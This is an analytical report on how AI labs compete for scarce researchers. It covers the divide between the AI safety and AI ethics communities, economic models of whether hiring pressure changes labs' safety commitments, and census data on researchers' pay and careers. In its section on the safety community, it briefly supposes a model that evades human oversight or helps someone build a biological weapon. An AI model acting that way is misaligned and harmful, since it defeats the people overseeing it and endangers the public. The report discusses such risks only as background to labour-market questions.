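# Recruiting AI researchers: the academic and industry communities and their effect on company values

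## The two research communities and the question about company values

AI companies recruit from a small group of researchers, many of whom trained at universities and some of whom still teach there. These researchers disagree with one another, and often with their employers, about how much to publish, whether to work for armed forces, how strictly governments should regulate AI and how dangerous the technology is. A company that cannot easily replace these researchers has a reason to care what they think, but it is much less clear whether this changes what the company says or does about safety.

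### What researchers do, and why a few of them matter

AI researchers try to give a model (a program that learns its behaviour from data) new abilities, or to find out what an existing model is doing and how it might fail. Most of the work is experimental. A researcher changes the training method or the data, tests the change on a small model, and uses the results to argue for or against trying it in a large training run. At a frontier lab (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that trains the most capable general-purpose models), that run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher whose judgement prevents one bad run saves the lab several times what it pays him.

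We can only guess how many people have that judgement. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalls an AI technologist telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He adds that the number has since grown. The estimate is hearsay, and it covers only the very top of the talent pool, the people a frontier lab would consider hiring for research. But recruiters act as if it were roughly true. A Reuters story in Kuwait Times describes OpenAI and Google courting "individual contributors", employees valued for their own work, which "can make or break companies".

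AI researchers' pay is small compared with what large companies spend on building AI. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the combined 2025 spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that some OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million that year. Fifty people at $10 million each would cost $500 million, or about half of one per cent of the four companies' average spending. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also argued that researchers' pay is small relative to other AI spending, according to The Information. A lab that can afford almost any salary will fight hard to keep a researcher, but it may find it cheaper to give an unhappy one a raise than to change the policy that researcher dislikes.

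### What a university rewards and what a company rewards

In the American system, a new professor typically has about six years to earn tenure, after which the university can dismiss her only for serious cause. The tenure committee considers her publications, what scholars elsewhere think of them, and the grants she has won. Her doctoral students do much of the laboratory's work, and their later careers count towards her reputation. Nearly all of this depends on publishing, so unpublished work does little for her career.

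A company pays for results it can use. Its researchers may still publish, but the company decides what and when, and a method that improves the product may be worth more if kept secret. In exchange, researchers get a salary, shares, a staff of engineers and, above all, computing power, meaning access to the specialised chips used to train models. Top researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach, as well as money (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Zuckerberg has implied that Meta can offer more computing power per researcher than its rivals.

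*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six leading American universities, dividing the credit for joint papers by authorship. The universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers received 119,845 citations and the universities' 78,858. That is about 78 citations per paper for the companies and 22 for the universities. Some of the gap must reflect the fame of the companies' models. Still, a scientist who wants other scientists to read her work has a reason besides salary to leave the university.

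Academic and industry researchers are rewarded differently, which gives some reason to expect different outlooks. Secrecy hurts a professor more than it hurts an employee with shares, who also gains when the company sells more. But people also choose jobs for their rewards, so any difference in outlook may have existed before they took their jobs.

### How researchers moved into companies

- 2012 to 2013: Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google bought their company and employed Hinton part-time, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run its new AI laboratory. Both professors kept their university posts.
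- 2014: Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis and two others had founded in 2010 to build general-purpose AI.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, left Google to join it.
- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They had left because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.
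- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Digital Watch's *Silicon Valley fights over AI elite* dates the sharper contest for researchers from that point.
- 2025: The contest became one of pay. Meta hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a core laboratory of about 50 people, as Fortune (2025) reported in September. OpenAI reportedly answered a competing start-up with retention bonuses above $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more, while Google DeepMind reportedly held some leavers to paid noncompete periods of six to twelve months.
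- 2026: Researchers at several labs pressed executives to pause development, as The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) recounts, and by November employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

Anthropic's origin matters for researchers' bargaining power because a frontier lab that loses a group of senior researchers may face a new competitor as well as vacancies. The competitor's founders can recruit by arguing that their old employer had the wrong values.

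### AI safety and AI ethics

AI researchers are divided by employer, and also between two communities that both aim to protect people from AI but mean rather different things by it.

Researchers in the AI safety community worry mainly that people will lose control of advanced AI or misuse it catastrophically. For example, a model might evade human oversight or help someone build a biological weapon. The community's ideas come largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

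Researchers in the AI ethics community are mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and concentrated power. The community grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women. Its members tend to look for the cause of a harm both in the system and in the institutions that build and deploy it.

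Both communities have had members in universities and in companies from early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries about AI into a technical research agenda, had authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. When Joy Buolamwini led the best-known study of face analysis in 2018, she was at MIT and her co-author Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has written on the relation between the two fields, lists posts at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, 795 papers on safety and reliability had university authors and 383 had company authors, though this broad category includes bias as well as control.

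Where researchers work makes some difference to what they study. Strauss and colleagues also found that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics, while companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. A student who wants to study discrimination by AI systems therefore has fewer obvious places to work in industry than one who wants to study loss of control.

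How separate the two communities are depends on which researchers one counts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. That figure seems to count only ties between specialists, because the separate rates they give, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, combine to exactly 83.1% on that assumption. But many researchers fall between the two groups, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had published work that used the vocabulary of both fields.

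Open hostility between the two fields is uncommon in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how they treat the other field. The model classified 95.4% as disengagement, which mostly means they ignored the other field or mentioned it in passing, and only 32 papers as radical confrontation. Most papers on any subject ignore neighbouring fields, so the 95.4% is weak evidence of a feud.

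The two communities disagree about priorities. Many ethics researchers hold that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems are already harming. The engineering side replies that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. Safety has recently drawn more attention than ethics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, which is sharply critical of the safety community, classified 69,290 conference papers and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. A language model sorted the papers using Silva's definitions, so different definitions would change the exact shares, but they probably would not eliminate a twelvefold rise.

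A company therefore has no single set of "researchers' values" to satisfy. A promise to test whether models can help people build biological weapons may impress a safety researcher but matter little to an ethics researcher.

### The claim, link by link

The press has suggested since at least May 2024 that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, suggested this after Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned over safety and joined Anthropic in a similar job. By October 2026, an investor in OpenAI had made a stronger claim to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

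Company values here are the principles a company states and the conduct that shows whether it follows them. The principles and the conduct need separate evidence, because a company can publish a principle and then ignore it. Recruitment pressure is the influence researchers have on an employer because it needs to hire and keep them. This is narrower than staff influence in general. An executive who changes his mind after an employee shows him a worrying experimental result is responding to the result, and might have done so even if the employee were easy to replace.

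Spelled out, the claim is a chain of five links, and each can fail separately.

1. Researchers are scarce. This may be true of a hundred stars and false of their colleagues. It may also stop being true: some researchers told Axios they fear that AI systems will automate enough of their work to erode their bargaining power.
2. They hold views that differ from management's. Many executives also say that AI poses grave risks, so on some questions there may be no gap to exert pressure across. Researchers also disagree among themselves. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic are confident that humans can keep control of much stronger models, while others would pause training now, and a staff split like that may not push its employer anywhere in particular.
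3. They act on those views when choosing jobs. A researcher can think his employer reckless and stay for the shares or the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has himself expressed concern that new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios. Leike's move fits the claim, but it is one man's move.
4. Companies respond in words. They need not. A lab can offer more money or computing power instead, or hire people who do not mind.
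5. Companies respond in deeds. OpenAI presented Leike's team as vital and, according to Fortune's earlier reporting, never gave it the computing and other resources it had promised. The team lasted less than a year.

The last two links are also the easiest to mistake for evidence of the whole chain, because a company may talk about safety and act on it without any pressure from recruitment. Its founders may believe what they say. Anthropic's founders left their old jobs over safety before they had a company to staff. Such founders will also attract people who agree with them, and the resulting agreement between staff and policy would look like influence even though neither had changed the other. Public opinion and law may also explain what a company does. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives have adapted to a growing political backlash, and that the companies now see some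 regulation as inevitable and try to shape it in their favour. When OpenAI backed state AI bills in 2026, employees credited their own pressure, while a company spokesperson credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology.

Competition is harder to classify because it can make labs more cautious or less. A reputation for caution may attract customers as well as recruits. But The Irish Times found labs weighing calls for a pause against planned share listings, the progress of Chinese rivals, and the fear that an agreement to slow down together would break antitrust law.

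The companies' published safety frameworks show how hard these explanations are to separate. Each names the dangerous abilities that would oblige the lab to add safeguards or stop. Silva notes that the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most set no threshold for discrimination (the chip maker Nvidia and the model developer Cohere are exceptions). Labs would write such frameworks if they needed to please safety researchers more than ethics researchers, if their founders already shared the safety community's fears, or if their governments asked mainly about weapons and hacking. The content of a policy cannot show which explanation is correct. Timing would be better evidence, such as a policy that changed after researchers threatened to leave and before any law or public outcry required it. So would a comparison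 of labs that face the same laws and the same public but differ in how badly they need the people who object.

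## Why scarce researchers could change what their employers say and do

In economic theory, a company has to pay people extra for a job they dislike, and can pay them less if the job offers something they want. This difference in pay is called a compensating differential. If researchers want freedom to publish, or a promise that their work will not be used in weapons, an employer that offers it can hire them for less. The employer then has a financial reason to offer what researchers want, whatever its managers believe.

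Suppose a researcher has offers from two labs, A and B. He picks A when

A's pay + the value he puts on A's commitment > B's pay + the value he puts on B's commitment.

A researcher values a commitment at the amount of pay he would give up each year to have it. He may worry a great deal about AI and still put a low value on a lab's safety policy, perhaps because he thinks the policy will not work.

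### Whether scientists accept less pay in order to publish

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested the idea by comparing the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists had received. He compared offers to the same person because firms that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who earn more anywhere, and this would distort a comparison of average pay between firms. Firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own work offered less money. This held when he left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers to the same scientist.

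Stern also noted that publishing can raise pay. A firm that takes part in science learns of useful discoveries earlier, and may share the profit with its scientists. If so, scientists would give up more pay for the freedom to publish than the discount he measured.

Later surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. In Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence*, 1,400 junior life scientists gave the lowest salary they would accept for industry jobs that differed only in how freely they could publish. Some regarded publishing as a burden. Sauermann and Roach (2014) then used data on over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*. Some would hardly give up publishing at any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. A company that wants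 secrecy can therefore look for people who do not mind it, without paying them more.

This may leave the company with less able researchers. Candidates who trained at top institutions, or who rated their own ability highly, wanted more pay to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire even when the employer let them publish. The company still has some reason to want them. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists* matched a survey of industry researchers with their patents and found that those with a strong taste for science had produced more novel and influential ones. Able people do sometimes take a pay cut for work they like, for example to join start-ups, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*.

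None of these studies concerns AI safety. Publishing papers helps a scientist's career and, as Sauermann and Roach point out, someone who accepts lower pay to publish may be investing in higher pay later, and may leave once the investment has paid off. A lab's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities does less for its employees' careers, so it would have to appeal mainly to their principles. Still, the studies raise the question of whether the researchers who care about safety are also the ones AI labs most want.

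### A worked example

In an invented example, labs A and B want to hire the same 100 researchers. Only A has made a safety commitment.

| | A's pay | Value put on A's commitment | Total at A | Total at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 researchers | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 | $500,000 |
| 70 researchers | $300,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |

The 30 go to A and the 70 go to B. Without the commitment, A would have to match B's pay to get the 30, which would cost an extra $200,000 each, or $6 million a year. At these salaries, that is the most the commitment can be worth to A for hiring, and it is worth less if A could manage without some of the 30. (If A could also cut their pay to just over $250,000 without losing them, the figure would rise to almost $7.5 million.)

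A should make the commitment if it costs less than $6 million a year, even if A's managers think it is silly. If it costs $50 million, perhaps because A has to postpone a product, the benefit to hiring alone cannot justify it. So recruitment pressure of this size could justify a small testing team or more freedom to publish, but probably not a long pause in development.

A's policy also follows the views of a minority. Most of the 100 researchers hardly care about the commitment, but A would not have attracted them at $300,000 with or without it.

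B can win the 30 without making any commitment by raising its pay above $550,000. Pay at the real labs has risen so far that a commitment worth $250,000 to a researcher will rarely change his mind when a rival offers $10 million. But someone who already has several million dollars may give up much more for a principle than he would have as a student. Whether the pay war has weakened or strengthened researchers' influence depends on which effect is larger, and that can't be determined from theory.

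### Workers who share the employer's mission

The commitment may affect how hard a researcher works as well as which job he takes. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled organisations whose workers care about the organisation's purpose. They had mainly schools, hospitals and charities in mind, but also mention companies such as the cosmetics firm the Body Shop.

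In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs him e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus b, and also satisfaction worth θ if he believes in the mission. The employer cannot observe effort, so it has to encourage it through the bonus. The worker does best by choosing e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b from a success, and therefore chooses b to make (π − b)(b + θ) as large as possible. When the employer values success more than the worker does, and the worker has no very good offer elsewhere, the answer is

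b = (π − θ)/2 and e = (π + θ)/2.

Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A believer with θ = 0.2 works harder for a smaller bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time.

Once rivals bid high enough, the employer has to raise the bonus to keep the worker from leaving. A worker who believes in the mission will still accept a bonus smaller by θ, but even that worker is expensive to keep when a competitor is rich and profitable.

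Besley and Ghatak then let the employer choose the mission. They place possible missions on a line, with the employer's favourite at one point and the worker's at another. If the contract can specify the mission, the employer in their simplest example does best by choosing the point halfway between the two, because this compromise motivates the worker more cheaply than a bonus would. If it cannot, the employer hires the worker and then pursues the mission it prefers.

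AI labs look closer to the second case. An employment contract can fix a researcher's salary and shares, but it would be hard to write one that specifies how cautiously the lab must behave three years from now. Besley and Ghatak suggest that an employer might restrict its own future choices by becoming a nonprofit or appointing trustees, to prevent "mission drift", a gradual departure from the purpose for which people joined. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, though that alone does not show that its founders chose this structure to attract recruits.

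### When a promise persuades

Besley and Ghatak assume that workers can see what an employer's mission is, but applicants to an AI lab often have to take the lab's word for it. If the 30 researchers in the example think A will keep its commitment with probability p, the commitment is worth only p × $250,000 to them. They choose A if $300,000 + p × $250,000 is more than $500,000, so p has to be above 0.8 for A to recruit any of them.

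Cheap talk, a statement that its maker can make falsely or later drop without penalty, can persuade people when the lab has no reason to lie. For example, a lab that does military work gains little by hiding it from pacifists who will find out within a month and leave, so it would rather they never applied. Cheap talk may also be enough to persuade applicants who have other evidence, such as years of working with the founders.

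But a lab often has a reason to lie. An insincere A could make the same promise as a sincere A and save up to $6 million a year until the 30 found out. Researchers who realise this should give the promise little weight.

A costly commitment works better because an insincere lab would avoid it. Suppose A agrees to forfeit $20 million if an outside body finds it has broken its promise. If a deception would last three years, an insincere A would gain at most $18 million from it and lose $20 million. A sincere A expects to lose nothing, so it can accept the terms. Giving outsiders the legal power to stop a release would have a similar effect. Reserving computing power for safety research costs even a sincere lab something, but it wants the research anyway.

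This only works if someone can tell when the lab has broken a promise. A lab that promises to act responsibly can do almost anything and claim to have kept the promise.

A lab's commitments to its researchers also weaken over time, because quitting is harder than turning down an offer. An employee who leaves may lose shares and have to give up colleagues and a half-finished project. A lab can therefore disappoint its staff to some extent before they quit. If recruitment pressure works mainly at the moment of hiring, we would expect labs to make generous promises to recruits and later quietly back away from them.

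### Why rivals copy a commitment, or all drop it

If B copies A's commitment, the 30 compare $550,000 at A with $750,000 at B, and go to B. A has lost its advantage but still bears the cost of the commitment, so it may as well drop it. B can then drop it too, because it pays more than A. After that, A could win the 30 back by making the commitment again. If salaries stay fixed and the commitment costs each lab less than the 30 are worth to it, the labs will keep adopting and dropping the commitment indefinitely.

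If both labs instead pay the same $500,000 and make the commitment, each hires 15 of the 30 researchers. A lab that dropped the commitment alone would lose its 15, so each lab keeps it as long as losing those researchers would be worse for the lab than keeping the commitment. Neither lab hires more of them than it would have if neither had made the commitment. Several labs could therefore have similar safety policies because they compete for staff and none wants to be the only one without a policy.

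Both labs would save money by dropping the commitment together, and they might not need an agreement to do it. One could announce that it cannot hold back while its rivals press ahead, and the other could say the same a week later. Their researchers might be furious, but they would have no more careful employer to go to. This is a weakness in researchers' influence, because their threat to leave depends on there being somewhere better. A new lab founded by dissatisfied researchers, as Anthropic was, could therefore matter even to researchers who never join it.

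### How sorting imitates influence

In the original example, lab A ends up with a cautious policy and 30 employees who value it, while lab B ends up with no policy and 70 employees who hardly care about having one. The result would be the same even if lab A's founder had written the policy before hiring anyone and no researcher had changed the founder's views since.

Economists call this sorting, and Besley and Ghatak found that competition tends to produce it. In their model, the only stable arrangement puts workers with employers who share their mission, because otherwise some employer and worker could both gain by pairing up. Some sorting happens before people apply for jobs. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 science and engineering doctoral students. Those who preferred industry already cared less about independence, publishing and recognition from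 other scientists, and more about salary and resources, than those who preferred universities.

Sorting can later give researchers influence. Once A employs the 30, it cannot abandon the commitment without losing them or paying them $6 million a year more. Besley and Ghatak similarly argue that a well-matched organisation becomes conservative and finds change expensive. A founder's sincere belief may therefore bind his successors, or the founder himself after he has changed his mind. But if a lab becomes less careful and the people who object leave, the remaining staff will approve of what it does.

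### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it, and voice means trying to change it from within. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and argue.

Exit can weaken voice. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of American public schools. When the schools deteriorate, richer families move their children to private ones, and the parents who stay and complain lose their most influential allies. Likewise, a researcher who resigns from a lab over safety may be the person who used to raise it in meetings. His departure can still do some good, because exit also signals dissatisfaction, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. But managers may attribute a resignation to money or boredom unless he explains it. A researcher may be most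 effective if he stays and complains, and managers know he could easily get another job.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers had won concessions from their employers because they were scarce and shared a strong culture. The definition he uses describes bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had made the same point a year earlier when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet".

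Belfield went through five factors that affect workers' bargaining power, and thought four of them favoured AI researchers:

- Their employers sell products that need constant maintenance, often to consumers who may react to bad publicity.
- The work requires skills that are hard to replace.
- Demand for researchers exceeds supply, as high salaries show.
- Researchers are willing to act together and to leave.
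- The structure of bargaining favours employers, because few technology workers belong to unions and many have signed agreements not to disclose what they know.

As evidence that researchers are willing to leave, he cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of technology workers generally. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, 31% of whom said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That is a large share, but respondents did not have to act on their answers. Only 17% of those invited took part, and they were more likely to work at universities than those who did not, so many of them may never face the choice.

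Belfield's argument is plausible, but his cases cannot show that scarcity caused the outcomes. His most prominent example, Google's retreat from a military contract in 2018, also involved a petition and press coverage, and Google depends on public goodwill. Employees who were easier to replace might have achieved the same with as much publicity. Belfield says researchers' position would weaken if there were more graduates, if work shifted from research to routine implementation, or if the community grew and its members no longer knew one another from the same small conferences.

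AI systems that do research would further weaken researchers' leverage. If A needed only 15 of the 30 researchers, its commitment would be worth at most $3 million a year, and if it needed none of them, the commitment would be worth nothing for hiring. The decline may not be steady, because losing a researcher who directs a hundred AI systems may hurt a lab more than losing one who works alone. For a time, a few people could therefore have more influence than the whole group once had. Researchers who expect to become replaceable have a reason to ask now for commitments that will bind the lab afterwards.

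### Observations that would separate the explanations

The first question is whether researchers give up anything for a safety commitment. One could use Stern's method to test this, by collecting several offers made to the same AI researchers and checking whether the more careful labs offer less money and whether people accept those lower offers. If nobody takes a lower offer from a careful lab, its commitment does little to help it recruit.

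If researchers do accept lower pay because of a lab's commitment, we still have to find out why the lab made it. Researchers' influence on the lab, researchers choosing labs that already share their values, and leaders' sincere belief should each produce different evidence.

| What to observe | Influence | Sorting | Sincere belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key researchers threaten to leave | The lab moves towards what they want | The policy stays and they leave | The lab moves only if their arguments convince its leaders |
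| Researchers become easy to replace | The commitment weakens | The policy stays and still attracts people who like it | The commitment stays |
| The commitment starts to cost far more than it saves in hiring | The lab drops it | No clear prediction | The lab keeps it, at least for a while |
| Executives discuss the policy in private | They talk about what recruits want | They look for recruits who suit the policy | They talk about the danger itself |

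The timing of a lab's change in conduct can mislead, because a threatened resignation may alert leaders to a danger and sincerely change their minds, which would look the same as giving in to pressure. Decisions that researchers cannot see are better evidence of what leaders believe, since a lab that is careful only to please its staff has no reason to be careful where they will never find out. Surveys that follow the same employees for several years would help identify sorting. If a lab's staff become more cautious overall but no individual's views change, the shift must have come from who joined and who left.

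## Career records of who AI researchers are and where they work

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks the careers of about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 in unusual detail, by linking their scientific papers to the US Census Bureau's employment data. By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001. Those outside universities were younger than their academic colleagues and more often men, and the best paid of them earned about five times as much as the best-paid academics.

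Who AI researchers are and where they work affects how much power they have over an employer. A company that hires mostly from graduate schools faces different demands than one that has to hire professors away from universities.

### How the study finds AI researchers

Many earlier studies tracked researchers through their publications and lost track of those who stopped publishing, as many do after joining a company. Akcigit and colleagues used wage records. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that US employers report wages to state agencies every quarter, and that the Census Bureau links workers to employers by Social Security number. This makes it possible to follow a worker from job to job.

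The hard part was working out which worker had written which paper. A paper gives its author's name and institution but no date of birth, and many people share a name. The matching had three steps:

1. Search the Census files for people with the author's name within 50 miles of the institution.
2. Find the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers.
3. Keep a person only if the wage records show him working for that institution within two years of the paper.

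This method matched 63% of paper-author pairs. It tends to miss people who live far from the institution they list and graduate students whose stipends do not appear in wage records. The match rate hardly changed over the two decades, so the missing authors probably do not explain the trends, although they could affect the level in any one year.

The study counts someone as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most is artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. This includes a person who wrote one paper on image recognition as a student and now manages software for a bank. The study cannot exclude such people because the wage records give the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation. "Industry" is also broad and covers any employer that is not a college,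 university or similar school. Academics over 45 who left often went into health care. The 42,000 researchers are therefore a much wider group than the talent pool of a frontier lab.

### How companies came to employ most of them

In the study's data, the number of AI researchers in universities roughly tripled, from 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020. The number working elsewhere grew more than sixfold over the same period, from 3,500 to 22,500.

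Most industry researchers did not come from university jobs. Over the whole period, 28,000 people worked in industry at some point and 20,500 in universities. There were only 42,000 people in total, so about 6,500 must have done both. That leaves more than three quarters of the industry researchers with no university job on record. Some of them had been students on stipends or had left a university before 2001. Still, companies seem to have grown mainly by hiring people at the start of their careers, and much less by hiring university staff.

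The academics who left were mostly young too. In 2021, 6.6% of academics under 40 left for industry, up from 4.4% in 2010. The rate among those aged 40 and over was only 1.1%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Using a different database, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. If these are also the people whose opinions other researchers respect, universities lose more influence than the departure rates indicate.

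Akcigit and colleagues also found that the increase after 2017 was in moves to large, old companies (at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business). Each year 3.8% of young academics moved to such a company, up from 2.6%, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6%. They connect this with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which favored companies with a lot of data and computing power. The explanation is plausible, but Google, founded in 1998, reached 20 years at about the same time. Depending on how the Census Bureau dates the company, part of the increase could be moves to Google that would previously have been counted under other employers. OpenAI and Meta were too young to qualify as old companies, so the result is little help in comparing frontier labs with one another.

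Some AI researchers work in both academia and industry. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true figure is higher because the wage records leave out most consulting.

### Age, sex and pay

| | Universities, about 2000 | Universities, about 2020 | Industry, about 2000 | Industry, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 42 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
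| Women | 16% | 29% | 19% | 23% |
| Women among the top 10% of earners | 8% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Pay at the 90th percentile | $183,500 | $185,700 | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Pay at the 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1.94 million |

At the 99th percentile, the gap between industry and university pay in AI grew from $294,000 a year in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021 (in 2015 dollars), an increase of about 400%. The gap grew for scientists in every field, by 75% overall. The real gap in AI is probably larger, because the records include share options only once an employee has exercised them.

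Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation. Akcigit and colleagues think this is mainly because the field took on more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn little. The 90th percentile barely moved, so there is no sign that senior professors took large pay cuts.

Three years after changing jobs, academics who had moved to industry were earning 63% more, relative to their earlier pay, than similar academics who had moved to another university. (For scientists in general, the difference was 23%.) This is a better guide to the income professors give up for academic freedom than the $1.5 million, which compares the best-paid people in industry with the best-paid professors. Those are different people, and the ones in industry might not have become top professors had they stayed in academia. Even the 63% probably overstates what a typical professor could gain by leaving,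 because the people with the best offers are the most likely to leave.

An industry researcher who returned to a university in protest at his employer's conduct would therefore give up much of his pay, about four fifths at the 99th percentile, as well as the company's computing power. Most such researchers would probably rather go to another company, so a lab has less to fear from universities than from its competitors.

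Women's share rose faster in universities than in industry. In the second decade, women earned on average 28% less than men in industry and 17% less in universities. These figures could mean that women avoided companies or that companies passed them over. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare people whose papers had scored about the same. Acceptance raised male students' chance of a job at a top technology company and female students' chance of a tenure-track post. It made no difference to men's chance of a tenure-track post or women's chance of a job at a top technology company. Men and women with equally good papers were therefore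 going to different places, though this could still reflect either their own choices or the recruiters'.

### Researchers born abroad

The share of industry AI researchers born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021. Between the same periods, the share born in China rose from 15% to 19%, and the share born in India rose from 8% to 10%. Akcigit and colleagues give birthplaces for researchers in industry but not in universities.

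The number of Americans grew by about 4,300 even though their share fell. The number of Chinese-born researchers grew by about 2,300, and Indian-born researchers by about 1,200. We can't tell from birthplace where someone studied or what passport he holds. Citizenship matters for bargaining power, because a researcher whose visa depends on his employer takes a larger risk when he resigns or complains. A workforce with more people in that position might resign or complain less than we would expect from its scarcity. But many foreign-born researchers are citizens or permanent residents, and the study has no data on visas.

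The evidence on migration since 2021 is thinner. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the United States as still attracting the largest share of elite AI researchers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of weather forecasting that makes comparisons with AI, calls the American lead only marginal as of 2024 and increasingly fragile, because of hostility to immigration, political instability and better opportunities elsewhere. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built a leading model with domestic researchers, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad. If more Chinese researchers stay at home, American labs will have fewer candidates, and the researchers they already employ will be harder to replace.

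China is also the largest gap in the international data. Miserocchi and colleagues matched about 150,000 computer scientists around the world to profiles on an online professional network. About 45% of them had lived or worked in the United States, while Germany, India, the UK, China and Canada accounted for 3% to 6% each. China produces a large share of the world's AI papers, so its small share here probably reflects who uses the network. Descriptions of AI researchers based on these sources largely cover researchers in America.

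### Where new PhDs go

The usual evidence that universities are losing their graduates comes from the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to companies and 41.6% to universities. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to universities, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a much smaller shift away from academia. In their data, 61% of computer science PhDs who graduated in 2005 were working in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who graduated in 2020. Their figures differ from the AI Index's partly because they cover all of computer science, while the AI Index counts only AI specialists. They also looked at people three years after graduation. First jobs can mislead in either direction because some graduates join a company and later return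 to academia, while others take a temporary university post and then leave. Both sources show academia's share falling, but 47% and 20% imply very different numbers of young researchers whom a company would have to win over.

Miserocchi and colleagues also counted how many PhDs joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. The share rose from 5% to 11% for the 2020 class, so almost nine in ten still went elsewhere. The list includes two companies not usually considered frontier labs and omits OpenAI and Anthropic.

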